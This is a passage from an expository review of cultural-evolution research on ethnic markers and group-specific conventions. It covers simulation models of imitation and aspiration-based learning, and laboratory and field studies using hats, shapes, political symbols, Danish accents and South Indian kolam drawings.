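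At e = 0 the larger type has no advantage, so any division between the two types can last, but nothing restores the division if it changes. In a small population, chance alone could eventually eliminate one type. The equations leave out chance because they assume large groups. A version of the model that simulates individual agents, presented in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (Rollins 2010), needs at least 1,000 agents in each group to reproduce the original results accurately.

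### When does spatial separation matter?

McElreath and colleagues concluded that marked groups need spatial separation to form but not always to last. They repeated their first example with perfect sorting and no recombination (e = 0 and r = 0). Behaviour and marker quickly became so closely linked that newcomers no longer did worse than locals. Migration then mixed the two groups until both contained the same mix of the two types.

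The type that had formed in the second group ended up more common. Marker and behaviour became linked sooner in the first group, so migrants from the second group were no longer at a disadvantage there, while migrants in the opposite direction still were. Since no type has an advantage at e = 0 once the link is complete, the second group's type kept its lead.

They describe this case of accurate sorting as "e ≈ 1", which must be a slip. By their definition, meetings are random at e = 1, and the figure that illustrates the case uses e = 0.

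McElreath and colleagues report that the mixed arrangement is a stable equilibrium only if e and r are very small. At somewhat larger values, both types remain for a long transition period. The arithmetic for copied markers also gives long transitions, but it suggests that even at very small positive values of e, the arrangement is not stable and declines extremely slowly. Two types of exactly equal size would stay equal, but any accidental lead would grow.

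If the groups remain partly separate, both types can last permanently even when e is well above 0, because each is the majority in its own group. The same payoffs determine how much migration the two types can withstand. In an example with two groups of equal size, δ = 0.5, markers that predict behaviour perfectly and no recombination, imitation increases the local majority each round and migration reduces it. Both types last only if the groups stay different enough for a small overall lead by one type to shrink again.

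| Share of random meetings (e) | Highest migration rate per round at which both types last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% |

The more strongly agents sort by marker, the less migration the two conventions can withstand. With strong sorting, newcomers mostly meet others with their own marker, so they do nearly as well as the locals and don't change. They accumulate and the groups blend until neither type has a place where it is the majority, and then the larger type slowly takes over. Weak sorting forces newcomers to assimilate, which preserves the difference between the two places but makes life harder for anyone who moves.

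In the first simulation by McElreath and colleagues, the two groups stayed distinct even though the migration rate was 2.5% at e = 0.25, which is above the limit for perfect markers. This is probably because about one in ten people mixed up marker and behaviour in every round. That kept the markers imperfect, so local majorities kept more of their advantage over newcomers.

### Do people really avoid outsiders?

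The model works best when people prefer partners with their own marker (low e) and learn norms and markers as a package (low r). McElreath and colleagues argue that natural selection would favour both tendencies because they help people coordinate more often, but that other demands on learning and social life may limit them.

McElreath himself later noted that models of this kind force people into contact with other groups and give them no benefit from it (Bunce and McElreath 2017, *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*). Real people nearly always choose to deal with outsiders to some extent, for instance to trade. The Fur and the Baggara of western Sudan have kept different norms for generations despite frequent contact, while some immigrant groups in the United States have quickly adopted the norms around them.

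Bunce and McElreath studied the Matsigenka, an indigenous people in the Peruvian Amazon, and their Mestizo neighbours, most of whom had come from the Andes. Bunce asked 74 of the 79 adults in a Matsigenka village, and 87 adults in two Mestizo towns, how people should behave in fourteen imagined situations involving subjects such as inheritance, wage labour and healthcare. About a third of the Matsigenka had spent weeks or months working among Mestizos, and a fifth had attended Mestizo-run schools.

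Those who had worked or traded with Mestizos, even frequently, showed little sign of having adopted Mestizo norms, while those who had attended the schools were more likely to hold them. Bunce and McElreath think the main reason is bargaining power, the ability to get a partner to follow one's own norm. A worker or customer can often choose among several employers or shops, but a pupil has little choice. Because the study did not assign anyone to school or work, and pupils are younger, other explanations remain possible, such as children being more open to new norms.

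Still, the workers' experience is hard to reconcile with a model in which people behave the same way with everybody and more mixed meetings always make a minority's convention less rewarding. People may instead learn a second way of behaving with outsiders. In a later model by Bunce (2021), minorities with a strong group identity can keep their own norms by also learning the majority's.

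## Can different conventions persist when differently marked agents meet often?

Groups that meet often could keep different conventions by following one custom among themselves and another with outsiders, as the Matsigenka workers may have done. In *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* (2020), the published version of *The emergence of segregation*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez tested whether simulated agents can learn this marker-conditioned behaviour from experience.

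### How the agents learn

Each agent has separate probabilities of choosing an action with partners who have its own marker and partners who have the other marker. It also has an aspiration, which is the payoff it treats as satisfactory. An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action with the same kind of partner if the action pays more than the aspiration, and less likely if it pays less. Other agents' payoffs don't affect this adjustment.

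Ozaita and colleagues took this rule from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. They do not print the formula for one of its steps, but Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, give it for the same rule. After each meeting, the agent makes two calculations:

1. It works out a stimulus, s. This is the payoff minus the aspiration, divided by the largest gap between the aspiration and any payoff in the game. It always lies between −1 and 1.
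2. It updates the probability p of the action it has just played. If s is positive, the new probability is p + (1 − p)ls. If s is negative, it is p + pls. The learning rate l sets how strongly the agent reacts.

Suppose a red agent has an aspiration of 1.1, a learning rate of 0.5 and a 50% chance of playing 0 with either kind of partner. It meets another red, both play 0, and it receives 1.5, which is 0.4 above its aspiration. The payoffs in the game are 1 and 1.5, so 0.4 is also the largest possible gap, and the stimulus is 0.4/0.4 = 1. The agent's probability of playing 0 with reds rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

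The agent then meets a blue, plays 0 again and mismatches. It receives 1, so the stimulus is −0.1/0.4 = −0.25. Its probability of playing 0 with blues falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.44, while the probability for reds stays at 0.75, so after two meetings the agent has begun to treat the two groups differently.

Some evidence suggests that people also ignore what others earn. Cimini and Sánchez point to experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Players responded to how much their partners cooperated, not to how much their partners earned. This is evidence against payoff-biased imitation, but it does not show that people in coordination games learn by comparing payoffs with an aspiration.

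### Why the aspiration matters

In their main simulations, Ozaita and colleagues had 500 agents interact 4,000 times each, with δ = 0.5, e = 0.5 and l = 0.5. They assigned markers and initial behaviour at random and averaged over 100 simulations. They varied the aspiration, which all agents shared.

The table shows how the rule works at three aspiration levels. The middle columns give the chance that an agent repeats an action it had a 50% chance of playing.

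| Aspiration | Chance of repeating after a match | Chance of repeating after a mismatch | Share of meetings that match in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% | 57% | about half |
| 1.1 | 75% | 44% | almost all |
| 1.5 | 50% | 25% | about half |

Coordination was almost perfect at aspirations above 1 and up to 1.25, and close to one half at all others.

At an aspiration of 0.8, every payoff is satisfactory, so agents become more likely to repeat whatever they do. Six matches in a row on the same action raise its probability from 50% to over 99%. Agents therefore form fixed habits before the population has agreed on a convention, and later mismatches don't weaken them. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, studied the same rule with two players and found that a pair can lock into any outcome that satisfies both, including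 mismatches if the aspiration is below 1.

When Ozaita and colleagues reduced the learning rate to 0.05, agents with low aspirations coordinated more often, because habits took longer to form and the population had more time to agree.

An aspiration of 1.5 has the opposite problem. A match only just meets the aspiration, so it doesn't reinforce the action, while a mismatch halves the action's probability. After one mismatch, an agent that was certain to play 0 plays it with probability one half.

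Between 1 and 1.25, matches strengthen an action by more than mismatches weaken it, but mismatches still weaken it enough for an agent to give up an unpopular habit. We can derive the upper limit from the update rule. Suppose everyone in a group plays 0 with probability p, the stimulus after a match is g, and the stimulus after a mismatch is −d. There are four possible meetings:

- Both play 0, with probability p². The agent's probability of playing 0 rises by l(1 − p)g.
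- The agent plays 0 and its partner plays 1, with probability p(1 − p). It falls by lpd.
- The agent plays 1 and its partner plays 0, also with probability p(1 − p). It rises by l(1 − p)d.
- Both play 1, with probability (1 − p)². It falls by lpg.

The average change is l × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(g − d). If p is above one half, this is positive only when g is larger than d. g is proportional to 1.5 − A and d to A − 1, where A is the aspiration, so the majority grows only if A is below 1.25. With p = 0.6 and l = 0.5, the majority gains an average of 1.8 percentage points per meeting at an aspiration of 1.1 and loses 1.8 points at 1.4.

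### Three conventions in one population

Ozaita and colleagues note that without markers the whole population would reach a single norm. With markers, when learning succeeds, agents solve three separate coordination problems, one among reds, one among blues, and one between reds and blues. By the end of the simulations with aspirations between 1 and 1.25, all reds behaved the same way among themselves, and so did all blues. The two groups did not always choose the same action, and mixed pairs had their own convention.

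This diversity caused few mismatches. If two groups with different conventions treated everybody alike, they would mismatch in every mixed meeting, or 25% of all meetings when e = 0.5. The learning agents matched in nearly all mixed meetings, and most of their mismatches happened while they were still learning.

The mixed-pair convention was the weaker one. Agents' probabilities for outsiders became very similar but never identical, because only a quarter of meetings gave them practice. In simulations with slow learning, agents settled how to behave with their own group before they settled how to behave with the other. The mixed-pair convention was also the first to break down when the aspiration approached 1.25.

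However, Ozaita and colleagues found that agents still developed both kinds of convention without sorting, when meetings were random (e = 1) and half of them were mixed. As the aspiration rose, both kinds broke down together instead of one after the other. In the sorting model with fixed markers, by contrast, no minority keeps its convention at e = 1.

The simulated groups were always about equal in size, so the simulations do not show what happens to a small minority. Under the learning rule, a group's size would probably affect how fast it learns a convention more than which convention it learns. At e = 1, a member of a 10% minority meets its own group in 400 of 4,000 interactions. Those meetings could still produce a separate convention, since what the member learns from the majority does not change how it treats its own group. The majority would also be slow to learn the convention for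 mixed pairs, because its members meet outsiders only 10% of the time.

With only two actions, if the groups have different conventions, the convention for mixed pairs must match one of them. If reds play 0 among themselves and blues play 1, then either blues switch to 0 when they meet reds or reds switch to 1 when they meet blues. One group uses the same action with everyone, while the other has to learn two customs. The model has no penalty for learning the second custom, but for people it might mean learning a second language.

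### Do markers make groups different?

The reds' convention differs from the blues' in four of the eight possible patterns, and all eight are equally good for the agents. If each kind of pair is equally likely to settle on either convention, independently of the others, the two groups will end up with different conventions half the time. Markers would then make different conventions possible, but no more likely than a shared one.

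Ozaita and colleagues do not report how often the groups differed, but another of their experiments provides indirect evidence. They simulated two separate populations of 250 agents and checked how often both reached the same conventions. They also let the populations exchange one agent each at regular intervals.

| One agent moves from each population | Same-marker conventions agree | Mixed-pair conventions agree |
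|---|---|---|
| never | 20% | 45% |
| every 10N rounds | 21% | 48% |
| every N rounds | 28% | 60% |
| every 0.1N rounds | 50% | 100% |
| every 0.01N rounds | 100% | 100% |

If coin tosses decided the conventions, two isolated populations would agree on the mixed-pair convention 50% of the time. They would agree on the same-marker conventions 25% of the time, assuming that agreement means the reds in both populations do the same thing and so do the blues. The simulated figures of 45% and 20% are close to these.

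The second figure, 20%, also suggests that reds and blues within one population settled on their conventions roughly independently. If they had ended up with the same convention in 90% of populations, most populations would have had one of only two patterns, and the same-marker conventions would have agreed in 41% of comparisons. The figure would also have been 41% if reds and blues had differed in 90% of populations.

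Migration made the two places more alike but did not remove the difference in behaviour between markers. Both populations could end up with reds playing 0 and blues playing 1. In the model of McElreath and colleagues, migration between places creates the link between marker and behaviour. The learning agents don't need this link at the start, because they keep separate records for the two markers.

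### Mixing agents with different aspirations

Not everyone is likely to have an aspiration in the right range, so Ozaita and colleagues mixed "learning agents", whose aspiration was 1.1, with agents whose aspirations were 0.8 or 1.5.

| Share of learning agents | Same-marker conventions | Mixed-pair convention |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | survive imperfectly | survives imperfectly |
| 50% | survive in weakened form | lost |
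| 25% | very weak or lost | very weak or lost |

When 75% of the agents were learning agents, most of these usually, but not always, followed the conventions. The agents with high aspirations drifted towards the same conventions, because they too did better when they matched. Those with low aspirations split into four groups with fixed habits, one for each combination of actions towards insiders and outsiders. The largest group seems to have been the one that agreed with the learning agents.

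When learning agents made up 50% of the population, everyone still matched more often than chance, even the agents with high aspirations. At 25%, no conventions were left if the other agents had high aspirations. If the others had low aspirations, the learning agents adapted to their fixed habits and did slightly better than chance. A population with equal numbers of all three types behaved much like this low-aspiration case. Conventions between groups therefore need more agents who learn well than conventions within groups do, at least when mixed meetings are less common.

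In another version of the model, agents adjusted their aspirations with experience, each moving its aspiration a fraction h of the way towards its latest payoff after every meeting. The conventions survived when h was below about 0.005. At higher values they often broke down, again starting with the mixed-pair convention.

This seems to happen because success raises aspirations. If an agent's aspiration starts at 1.1 and the agent matches every time, its aspiration passes 1.25 after about 470 meetings when h is 0.001, but after ten when h is 0.05. In the slow case, the population has probably settled its conventions by then, and agents that always match never get a negative stimulus. In the fast case, agents become hard to satisfy while mismatches are still common, and they abandon actions that would have worked.

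Ozaita and colleagues also varied the population size from 200 to 1,500 and found no qualitative difference. They suggest that the mechanism could have worked in hunter-gatherer societies, though even their smallest population is large for a band of foragers.

### When one convention is better than the other

So far both conventions have been equally good. Ozaita and colleagues also simulated a game in which matching on 0 pays more than matching on 1, but playing 0 alone pays less than playing 1 alone:

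| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 0** | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| **Agent plays 1** | 1 | 1.5 |

With an aspiration of 1.1, all agents ended up playing 0 with everyone, whatever their markers. The researchers concluded that markers become irrelevant when one convention is better, because a higher payoff gives a stronger stimulus.

This explanation leaves out the lower payoff for playing 0 alone. Suppose half of a group is certain to play 0 and half is certain to play 1. Matches change nothing, since everyone is already certain. After a mismatch, a 0-player's chance of playing 0 again falls to 73%, while a 1-player's chance of playing 1 again falls only to 92%. The average probability of playing 0 drops from 50% to about 45% in one round. Repeating the calculation for later rounds shows that a large group that starts evenly split ends up with the worse convention.

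The published result may therefore depend on a detail of the simulation that the printed payoffs and rule do not include. For example, the better convention would win easily if the mismatch payoffs were swapped, so that the agent who played 1 received 0.75. Until someone repeats the simulation, it is safer to conclude that these agents all settle on one convention than that they reliably find the better one.

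In McElreath and colleagues' imitation model, by contrast, marked groups with different conventions emerged in the same kind of game even when the payoffs were far from equal.

The disagreement most likely comes from the populations' starting conditions. Ozaita and colleagues start all agents with random behaviour, so each of the three kinds of pair begins close to an even split. If the payoffs then push red pairs towards one convention, they push blue and mixed pairs towards it too. Equal payoffs create no such push, so chance can lead different kinds of pair to different conventions.

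The villages in the imitation model can start with different majorities. Suppose that matching on the better convention gives a payoff of 1.75, matching on the worse one gives 1.5, and any mismatch gives 1. If people meet at random, the better convention gives a higher average payoff only when over 40% of a village follows it. A village that starts at 50% adopts it, and one that starts at 30% loses it. Migrants who bring the better convention to the second village do badly there, so few people copy them. With too much migration, though, the villages could not stay different.

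Memory may matter too. Ozaita and colleagues compare their results with a bargaining model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, in which agents use their memory of past meetings to predict what a partner will demand. Agents in that model treat the two markers differently even when the possible agreements have different payoffs. Ozaita and colleagues think this is because the agents rely on memory. An agent who expects a poor deal from partners with a certain marker may keep accepting it, which gives those partners no reason to change.

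The result for the learning agents also concerns which conventions form, not which ones last. If all reds already played 1 among themselves, each would receive 1.5 per meeting. That is above an aspiration of 1.1, so none of them would change, even though they could all get 1.75 by switching together. Their worse convention would last alongside a better one among the blues. It would be vulnerable only if agents had aspirations above 1.5 or sometimes made mistakes. Izquierdo and colleagues found that even rare mistakes can greatly change where this learning rule leads, but the agents in these simulations never play another action by accident once they are certain of one.

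## Do people form separate conventions when they can see markers?

Simulated agents that learn from their own payoffs can develop a separate convention for each kind of pair, but people may learn differently. In 2022, Ozaita and colleagues put human players in almost the same situation, and nearly every group settled on a single convention and ignored the markers. In an older experiment, however, markers predicted behaviour well. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the players in the two experiments faced different problems.

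### The hat experiment

Ozaita and colleagues recruited 360 people, who played in a web browser in June 2021. Each player received a virtual hat, blue or yellow, and kept it throughout. The instructions explained that the hat had nothing to do with pay. A round went like this:

1. The software paired each player with another member of the group, usually a different one each time.
2. The player saw the partner's hat.
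3. Both players chose one of two actions without communicating.
4. Each gained 1 point if the actions matched and lost half a point if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero.

The paper's methods section gives the payoffs as 2 and −1, which is the same game at twice the scale.

Groups had 10 or 20 members and played 75 rounds. In half of the groups, players met partners regardless of hat. In the other half, players met a partner with the same hat 75% of the time, which corresponds to e = 0.5 when the hats are equally common. The plan was for six groups for each combination of group size and pairing rule, 24 in all.

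The researchers preregistered eight hypotheses before collecting the data. The main one was that players would come to choose their action according to their partner's hat. In almost all groups, however, everyone converged on the same action and used it with every partner.

The researchers calculated how often each player matched with same-hat and other-hat partners in the first 40 rounds. In most groups the players formed one cluster, whatever hats they wore. Matching often with both kinds of partner doesn't rule out hat-dependent behaviour, though, because players with a separate convention for each kind of pair would also match with everyone.

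A second, more informative measure compares how often players matched on their group's more popular action with how often they matched on the other one. In three of the groups of 10 with random partners, all the matches were on the more popular action, so no kind of pair can have had a different convention.

There were a few exceptions:

- In one group of 20 with random partners and another of 20 with mostly same-hat partners, behaviour did depend on the hats.
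- In one group of 10 with mostly same-hat partners, the blue hats and the yellow hats reached different conventions, and then one of the two began to take over.

The paper's conclusion suggests that small groups may be the likeliest place for hat-dependent behaviour, but the two clearest cases had 20 members.

These exceptions are far fewer than the learning model predicts. If blue pairs, yellow pairs and mixed pairs each settled on an action independently, all three would agree only a quarter of the time. About six of the 24 groups would then have ended up with one action for everyone, but nearly all of them did.

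### Why one convention won

A likely reason is that people apply what they learn with one partner to the next. An agent in the learning model that has matched on 0 with several blue partners chooses at random when it first meets a yellow one, whereas a person is more likely to repeat what has just worked. If most players do this, all three kinds of pair adopt the same convention before the hats can make a difference.

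Ozaita and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people prefer the simplest strategy that works. They simulated a simpler version of their model in which each agent uses the same probabilities with every partner. They ran it 1,000 times for each group and tuned the learning rate to that group's results. Judging from plots, they found that it reproduced the spread of success rates better than the original model.

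Small groups also make it harder for two conventions to coexist. In a group of 10, suppose five players wear blue hats and play 0, five wear yellow hats and play 1, and each player makes the same choice with every partner. If partners are random, a yellow player has four possible partners who play 1 and five who play 0, so switching to 0 raises the chance of a match from 44% to 56%. Blue players have the same reason to switch to 1, and whichever colour starts switching first loses its convention.

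With same-hat partners 75% of the time, a yellow player who keeps choosing 1 earns an average of 0.63 points per round, while one who switches alone loses 0.13. Two conventions could therefore last, but if two of the five yellow players experiment at the same time, that is enough to end the yellow convention, because the other three then match more often if they switch too.

Pairing people with same-hat partners did not help groups agree faster either. In the first 40 rounds, groups of 10 matched more often with random partners, while groups of 20 matched more often with same-hat partners. Group size made no consistent difference.

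The players wanted to coordinate. Every 15 rounds they rated how they felt about each payoff, and in 92% of 2,448 answers they rated a match higher than a mismatch. Only five people consistently preferred a mismatch.

The hats did not create much loyalty either. After the game, players saw one answer from a person with a blue hat and one from a person with a yellow hat, and then estimated the number of dots in an image. Their estimates were not significantly closer to the answer from the person with their own hat colour (p = 0.19). Players who followed an arbitrary rule in a separate game, even though they lost points by doing so, were no better at coordinating.

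### When shapes came to predict behaviour

Efferson et al. (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, gave their players a lasting reason to behave differently. Each population had 10 players in two subpopulations of five. Both subpopulations played a coordination game with the actions A and B, but the better action depended on where a player was:

| | Both play A | Both play B | Mismatch |
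|---|---|---|---|
| **Subpopulation 1** | 41 points | 21 points | 1 point |
| **Subpopulation 2** | 21 points | 41 points | 1 point |

Nobody knew which subpopulation they were in. The game had 80 periods, each with four stages:

1. Every player chose A or B, and also a shape to display, a triangle or a circle.
2. One random player from each subpopulation moved to the other. Everyone knew that this happened, but not who had moved.
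3. Each player asked to meet either someone from their subpopulation with the same shape or anyone from their subpopulation.
4. The software formed the pairs, and players received their payoffs.

A player who had settled on A in subpopulation 1 could therefore end up among people who played B. Shapes did not affect payoffs directly, but if A-players mostly displayed triangles and B-players circles, a B-player could avoid a newcomer who still played A by asking for a partner with a circle.

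In one treatment, players kept the shapes they had chosen. In the control treatment, the software gave everyone a random shape after stage 2, so shapes could not become a reliable guide to behaviour.

The link between shape and behaviour was equally weak in both treatments during the first five periods. By the last five, it had become much stronger where players kept their shapes, but not in the control treatment. By then, 87% of players who kept their shapes asked for a partner with the same shape, while the share in the control treatment stayed at around 50%, as if players had no preference. Players who kept their shapes earned an average of 27.5 points per period, compared with 20.8 in the control treatment, mainly because they matched more often on the better action.

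Players usually kept both their behaviour and their shape or changed both, especially after a match on the better action. This supports the assumption of McElreath and colleagues that people treat the two as a package. However, players who did this after such a match were nearly always repeating their own successful combination, whereas people in their model copy the combinations of successful neighbours.

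### What happened when the researchers removed the hidden difference

Asking for the same shape was free, so the control group's 50% could have reflected either indifference or a mild liking for one's own kind. Efferson et al. therefore ran a second experiment in which players paid 1 point whenever they asked for and got a partner with the same shape. Everyone kept the shape they had chosen. One treatment otherwise repeated the first experiment, and the other two each changed one feature:

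| Treatment | Change | Link between shape and behaviour | Same-shape requests in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | grew | about 55–60% |
| Payoff-equivalent | a match on A or B paid 21 points in both subpopulations | fell to zero | about 15–25% |
| Fixed-marker | players chose a shape only once, in the first period | did not grow | about 15–25% |

The payoff-equivalent treatment resembled the hat experiment in design and result. Both actions were equally good for everyone, and all players in both subpopulations soon chose A, so shapes no longer predicted behaviour. Players could still choose their shapes and partners freely, but this did not preserve a second convention.

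In both experiments, people in a small mixed population tended to settle on one action when both actions were equally good for everyone. In the baseline treatment of Efferson et al., the payoffs kept both actions in use, and shapes helped players find partners who used the same one. These results do not show that markers alone can sustain two arbitrary conventions.

The payoff-equivalent treatment also has limits as a test. One player in five changed subpopulation every period, which probably made it hard for a local convention to take hold. In the model of McElreath and colleagues, equally good conventions can last in separate places if migration is low enough. Equal payoffs also made the best possible match worth 21 points instead of 41, so players had less to gain from coordinating well.

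### Do markers have to be freely chosen?

Efferson et al. concluded that markers must be changeable and must reflect some hidden difference. Their fixed-marker treatment supports this for their own setting. Each player moved about 16 times, so a shape chosen at the start soon gave no information about the player's subpopulation.

Markers and circumstances can both last. Someone who grows up in one region may keep its accent and many of its habits, so the accent predicts the habits even though nobody chose it. The fixed-marker treatment doesn't cover this case, because players kept the same marker while their situations changed.

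The hat experiment doesn't cover this case either, because its hats were fixed but unrelated to any difference between the players. Researchers could fill this gap by giving most players in blue hats a small bonus for one action and most players in yellow hats a small bonus for the other, without telling anyone who had which bonus.

### Choosing partners and choosing actions

The experiments also differed in what players could do with a marker. In the hat experiment, players saw their partner's hat before they acted but could not choose the partner, so it tested whether they adjusted their behaviour to the marker. In the shape experiment, players chose their action first and could then ask for a certain kind of partner, so it tested whether they would sort themselves by choosing partners.

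People used markers much more readily for sorting. But only the players with shapes had a hidden difference to deal with, so we can't tell whether sorting comes more naturally to people or whether the hat players had no use for their hats.

*Integration and diversity* (Goyal, Hernández and colleagues, 2021) tested partner choice on its own, in a coordination game whose players preferred different actions. Players conformed to the majority's preferred action when the researchers linked everyone to everyone, but they always ended up with diverse actions when they formed their own links, whatever the links cost.

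Goyal and colleagues report that when links were free, players formed dense networks and linked more with others who shared their preference. They also settled on diverse actions faster than the fully linked groups settled on one. Choosing partners can therefore sustain two conventions among people with different tastes. The hat players had no such tastes, so partner choice alone might not have changed their result. In the payoff-equivalent treatment, players could choose partners and still settled on one action, which suggests that partner choice would not have been enough.

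### Does there have to be a link at the start?

Ozaita and colleagues point out that nothing linked hat colours to actions at the start of their experiment. They think hat-specific conventions might have become stable if they had begun by suggesting a different action for each colour. Even then, the experiment would not explain how such links arise outside the laboratory.

The two results differed because only the shape experiment kept producing a link between markers and actions, though both experiments began without one. Its players moved between places where different actions paid best, and they brought their shapes with them.

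Chance must also have produced some weak links between hat color and action. If five blue players and five yellow players all choose their first action at random, most blues will choose a different action from most yellows half the time. Several groups of 10 probably began this way, but the difference seldom lasted. Players met one partner at a time and had little chance to notice the pattern.

Markers could have much stronger effects when people already link them to particular options. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) ran an online coordination game with Americans around the 2020 presidential election. Each group was all Republicans or all Democrats. The two options were the neutral symbols @ and # in some groups, and images of a triumphant Donald Trump and a triumphant Joe Biden in others. Players earned the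 same for matching on either option.

Groups with neutral symbols took time to agree, and some chose @ while others chose #. With the political images, every Republican group quickly agreed on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden. Republican and Democratic groups therefore formed different conventions under identical payoffs, because the players already associated their group with an action.

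The researchers then changed the payoffs of some players in each group so that switching to the other option was best for them. In the neutral groups, many players whose payoffs had not changed also switched, and the spread to these players averaged 69% of the maximum possible. In the political groups, the change did not measurably spread. Some players switched and others refused, and the mismatches continued until the end.

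This comes close to testing an initial link, but Ehret and colleagues attached the political meaning to the actions, not to the partners, and never mixed Republicans with Democrats. We don't know whether both conventions would have lasted if Republicans and Democrats had played together and could see each other's party.

Later experiments have thus varied parts of the two designs without repeating either. The evidence on each difference is as follows:

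| Feature | Hat experiment | Shape experiment | Has anyone tested it on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden difference between players | no | yes | Yes. Without it, one convention won |
| Freely chosen markers | no | yes | Yes, but only with players who kept changing subpopulation |
| Choice of partner | no | yes | Yes, in a game with different tastes |
| Seeing the partner's marker before acting | yes | no | No |
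| Initial link between marker and behaviour | no | no | Not in a mixed population |

### Games that need different roles

In both experiments, two partners did best by doing the same thing. Random labels can matter much more when partners do best by doing different things. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, used the Hawk–Dove game, in which two people contest something valuable. Each does best by being aggressive if the other gives way, and by giving way if the other is aggressive.

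The researchers randomly gave half of the players a red label and the other half a blue one. A convention emerged that discriminated by colour and disadvantaged one group. The labels were as meaningless as the hats, and the players hadn't chosen them.

The difference probably comes from the game. If everyone plays the same action in a matching game, every pair succeeds, so using the hats can't improve the result. In Hawk–Dove, two aggressive players fight, and when both players give way, either could have gained by being aggressive. A rule such as "red insists and blue gives way" avoids both problems whenever the colours differ. Like the telephone custom in Oberlin, it gives the two partners different roles.

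The failure of the hats is therefore evidence about games where one action can suit everybody, and doesn't show that people generally ignore arbitrary labels. It also means a label may be most likely to affect behaviour where it makes one group worse off.

### Accents in Denmark

A Danish accent study illustrates that people bring expectations about real markers to a first meeting. In *Testing Theories about Ethnic Markers* (Ejstrup, Høgh-Olesen and colleagues, 2015), 4,603 Danes listened to recordings of four speakers, two local and two from elsewhere, and then imagined playing three games with each. One game measured generosity, one measured trust, and the third was a coordination game in which both people had to pick the same restaurant.

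Participants were more confident that they would coordinate with local speakers than with other speakers. The effect was strongest for people who lived in the same city as the speaker and weakened with distance. Participants were neither more generous towards local speakers nor more trusting of them. These results support the view that people use markers mainly to predict what others will do, not to decide whom to help.

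Their confidence was misplaced, however. Across the whole sample, 68% chose the same restaurant, "Odysseus", compared with 65% of people who lived in the same city as the speaker, a difference that was only marginally significant. Two people drawn from the whole sample would both have chosen Odysseus 46% of the time, compared with 42% for two people from the speaker's city.

One restaurant stood out to Danes everywhere, so a local accent gave no useful information about this choice. An accent might be more useful for customs that vary by region. The games were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by guessing wrong. The study is good evidence that people expect an accent to predict behaviour, but it does not show that groups with different accents keep different conventions.

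Accents are also hard to fake. In *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) found that listeners in the UK and Ireland could tell fake accents from real ones more often than chance, though some groups were much better than others. Accents are therefore more like the fixed hats than the freely chosen shapes.

### Kolam drawings in South India

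Some visible differences between people reveal little about which group they belong to. Many women in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu draw a kolam, a pattern of loops around a grid of dots, on the threshold of their house each morning, using rice powder or chalk. Kolams seem a good candidate for a marker because neighbours and visitors see them, and earlier writers had reported that styles differed between castes and regions.

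Tran, Kucharský and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Scope for Group Coordination in Stylistic Variations of Kolam Art*, analysed 3,139 kolam drawings by 192 women in the town of Kodaikanal. They broke each loop into a sequence of standard strokes and estimated how likely each woman was to follow one stroke with another. They also estimated how much of the variation in these habits was associated with the individual woman, her years of practice, caste and neighbourhood, and whether she had moved from elsewhere.

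The strokes fall into two families, orthogonal and diagonal, which differ in where a loop starts relative to the dots. Transitional strokes connect the two. The shares of the explained variation were:

| Habit | Individual | Years of practice | Moved from elsewhere | Caste | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between families | 63% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Choice of orthogonal strokes | 62% | 20% | 5% | 3% | 10% |
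| Choice of diagonal strokes | 83% | 7% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Choice of transitional strokes | 60% | 16% | 6% | 12% | 6% |

Caste, neighbourhood and origin together account for 10% to 24% of the variation in these features of women's kolam drawings. Most of the rest reflects individual style, so a passer-by would learn little about a woman's group from these features. Tran and colleagues conclude that the drawings are unlikely to work as ethnic markers, but add that nobody knows how much groups must differ for a marker to work.

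They suggest several reasons. Women share designs with each other and regard them as community knowledge. Clothing, names and the mark worn on the forehead already indicate caste and religion, and most people who see a kolam already know the household. People of different castes often have to work together in farming, so an obvious sign of difference might lose them useful partners.

Styles in other crafts can reflect social identity and group membership, as women's pottery did in research from the Ecuadorian Amazon that Tran and colleagues cite. The households in the kolam study were at most about 3 km apart, whereas McElreath and colleagues' model predicts that markers differ most clearly at the borders between groups with different norms. The kolam analysis also left out features such as symmetry, which might vary more between castes.

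The study also measured only kolam styles, the candidate marker. To find out whether these styles help anyone coordinate, researchers would need to know whether women with different styles follow different conventions in other matters, and whether people who see the drawings act on them.

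## What does keeping several conventions cost when groups meet?

Groups with different conventions lose nothing while their members stay apart. But people trade with, hire and work beside neighbours whose habits differ from their own. The loss then depends on how often members of the two groups meet and whether either group learns the other's conventions.

### The loss when nobody adapts

The studies described so far do not give a formula for this loss, but we can work one out from the coordination game. Suppose that everyone follows their own group's convention with every partner. Each mixed meeting then costs both partners the bonus δ. A minority member matches in a share 1 − e(1 − q) of meetings, and a majority member in a share 1 − eq. Averaged over the whole population, the loss per meeting is

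2eq(1 − q)δ.

If the minority makes up a fifth of the population (q = 0.2) and half of all meetings are random (e = 0.5), minority members match 60% of the time and majority members 90% of the time. The average loss is 0.2 × 0.4δ + 0.8 × 0.1δ = 0.16δ. With δ = 0.5, the average payoff falls from 1.50 to 1.42. Minority members average 1.30 and majority members 1.45.

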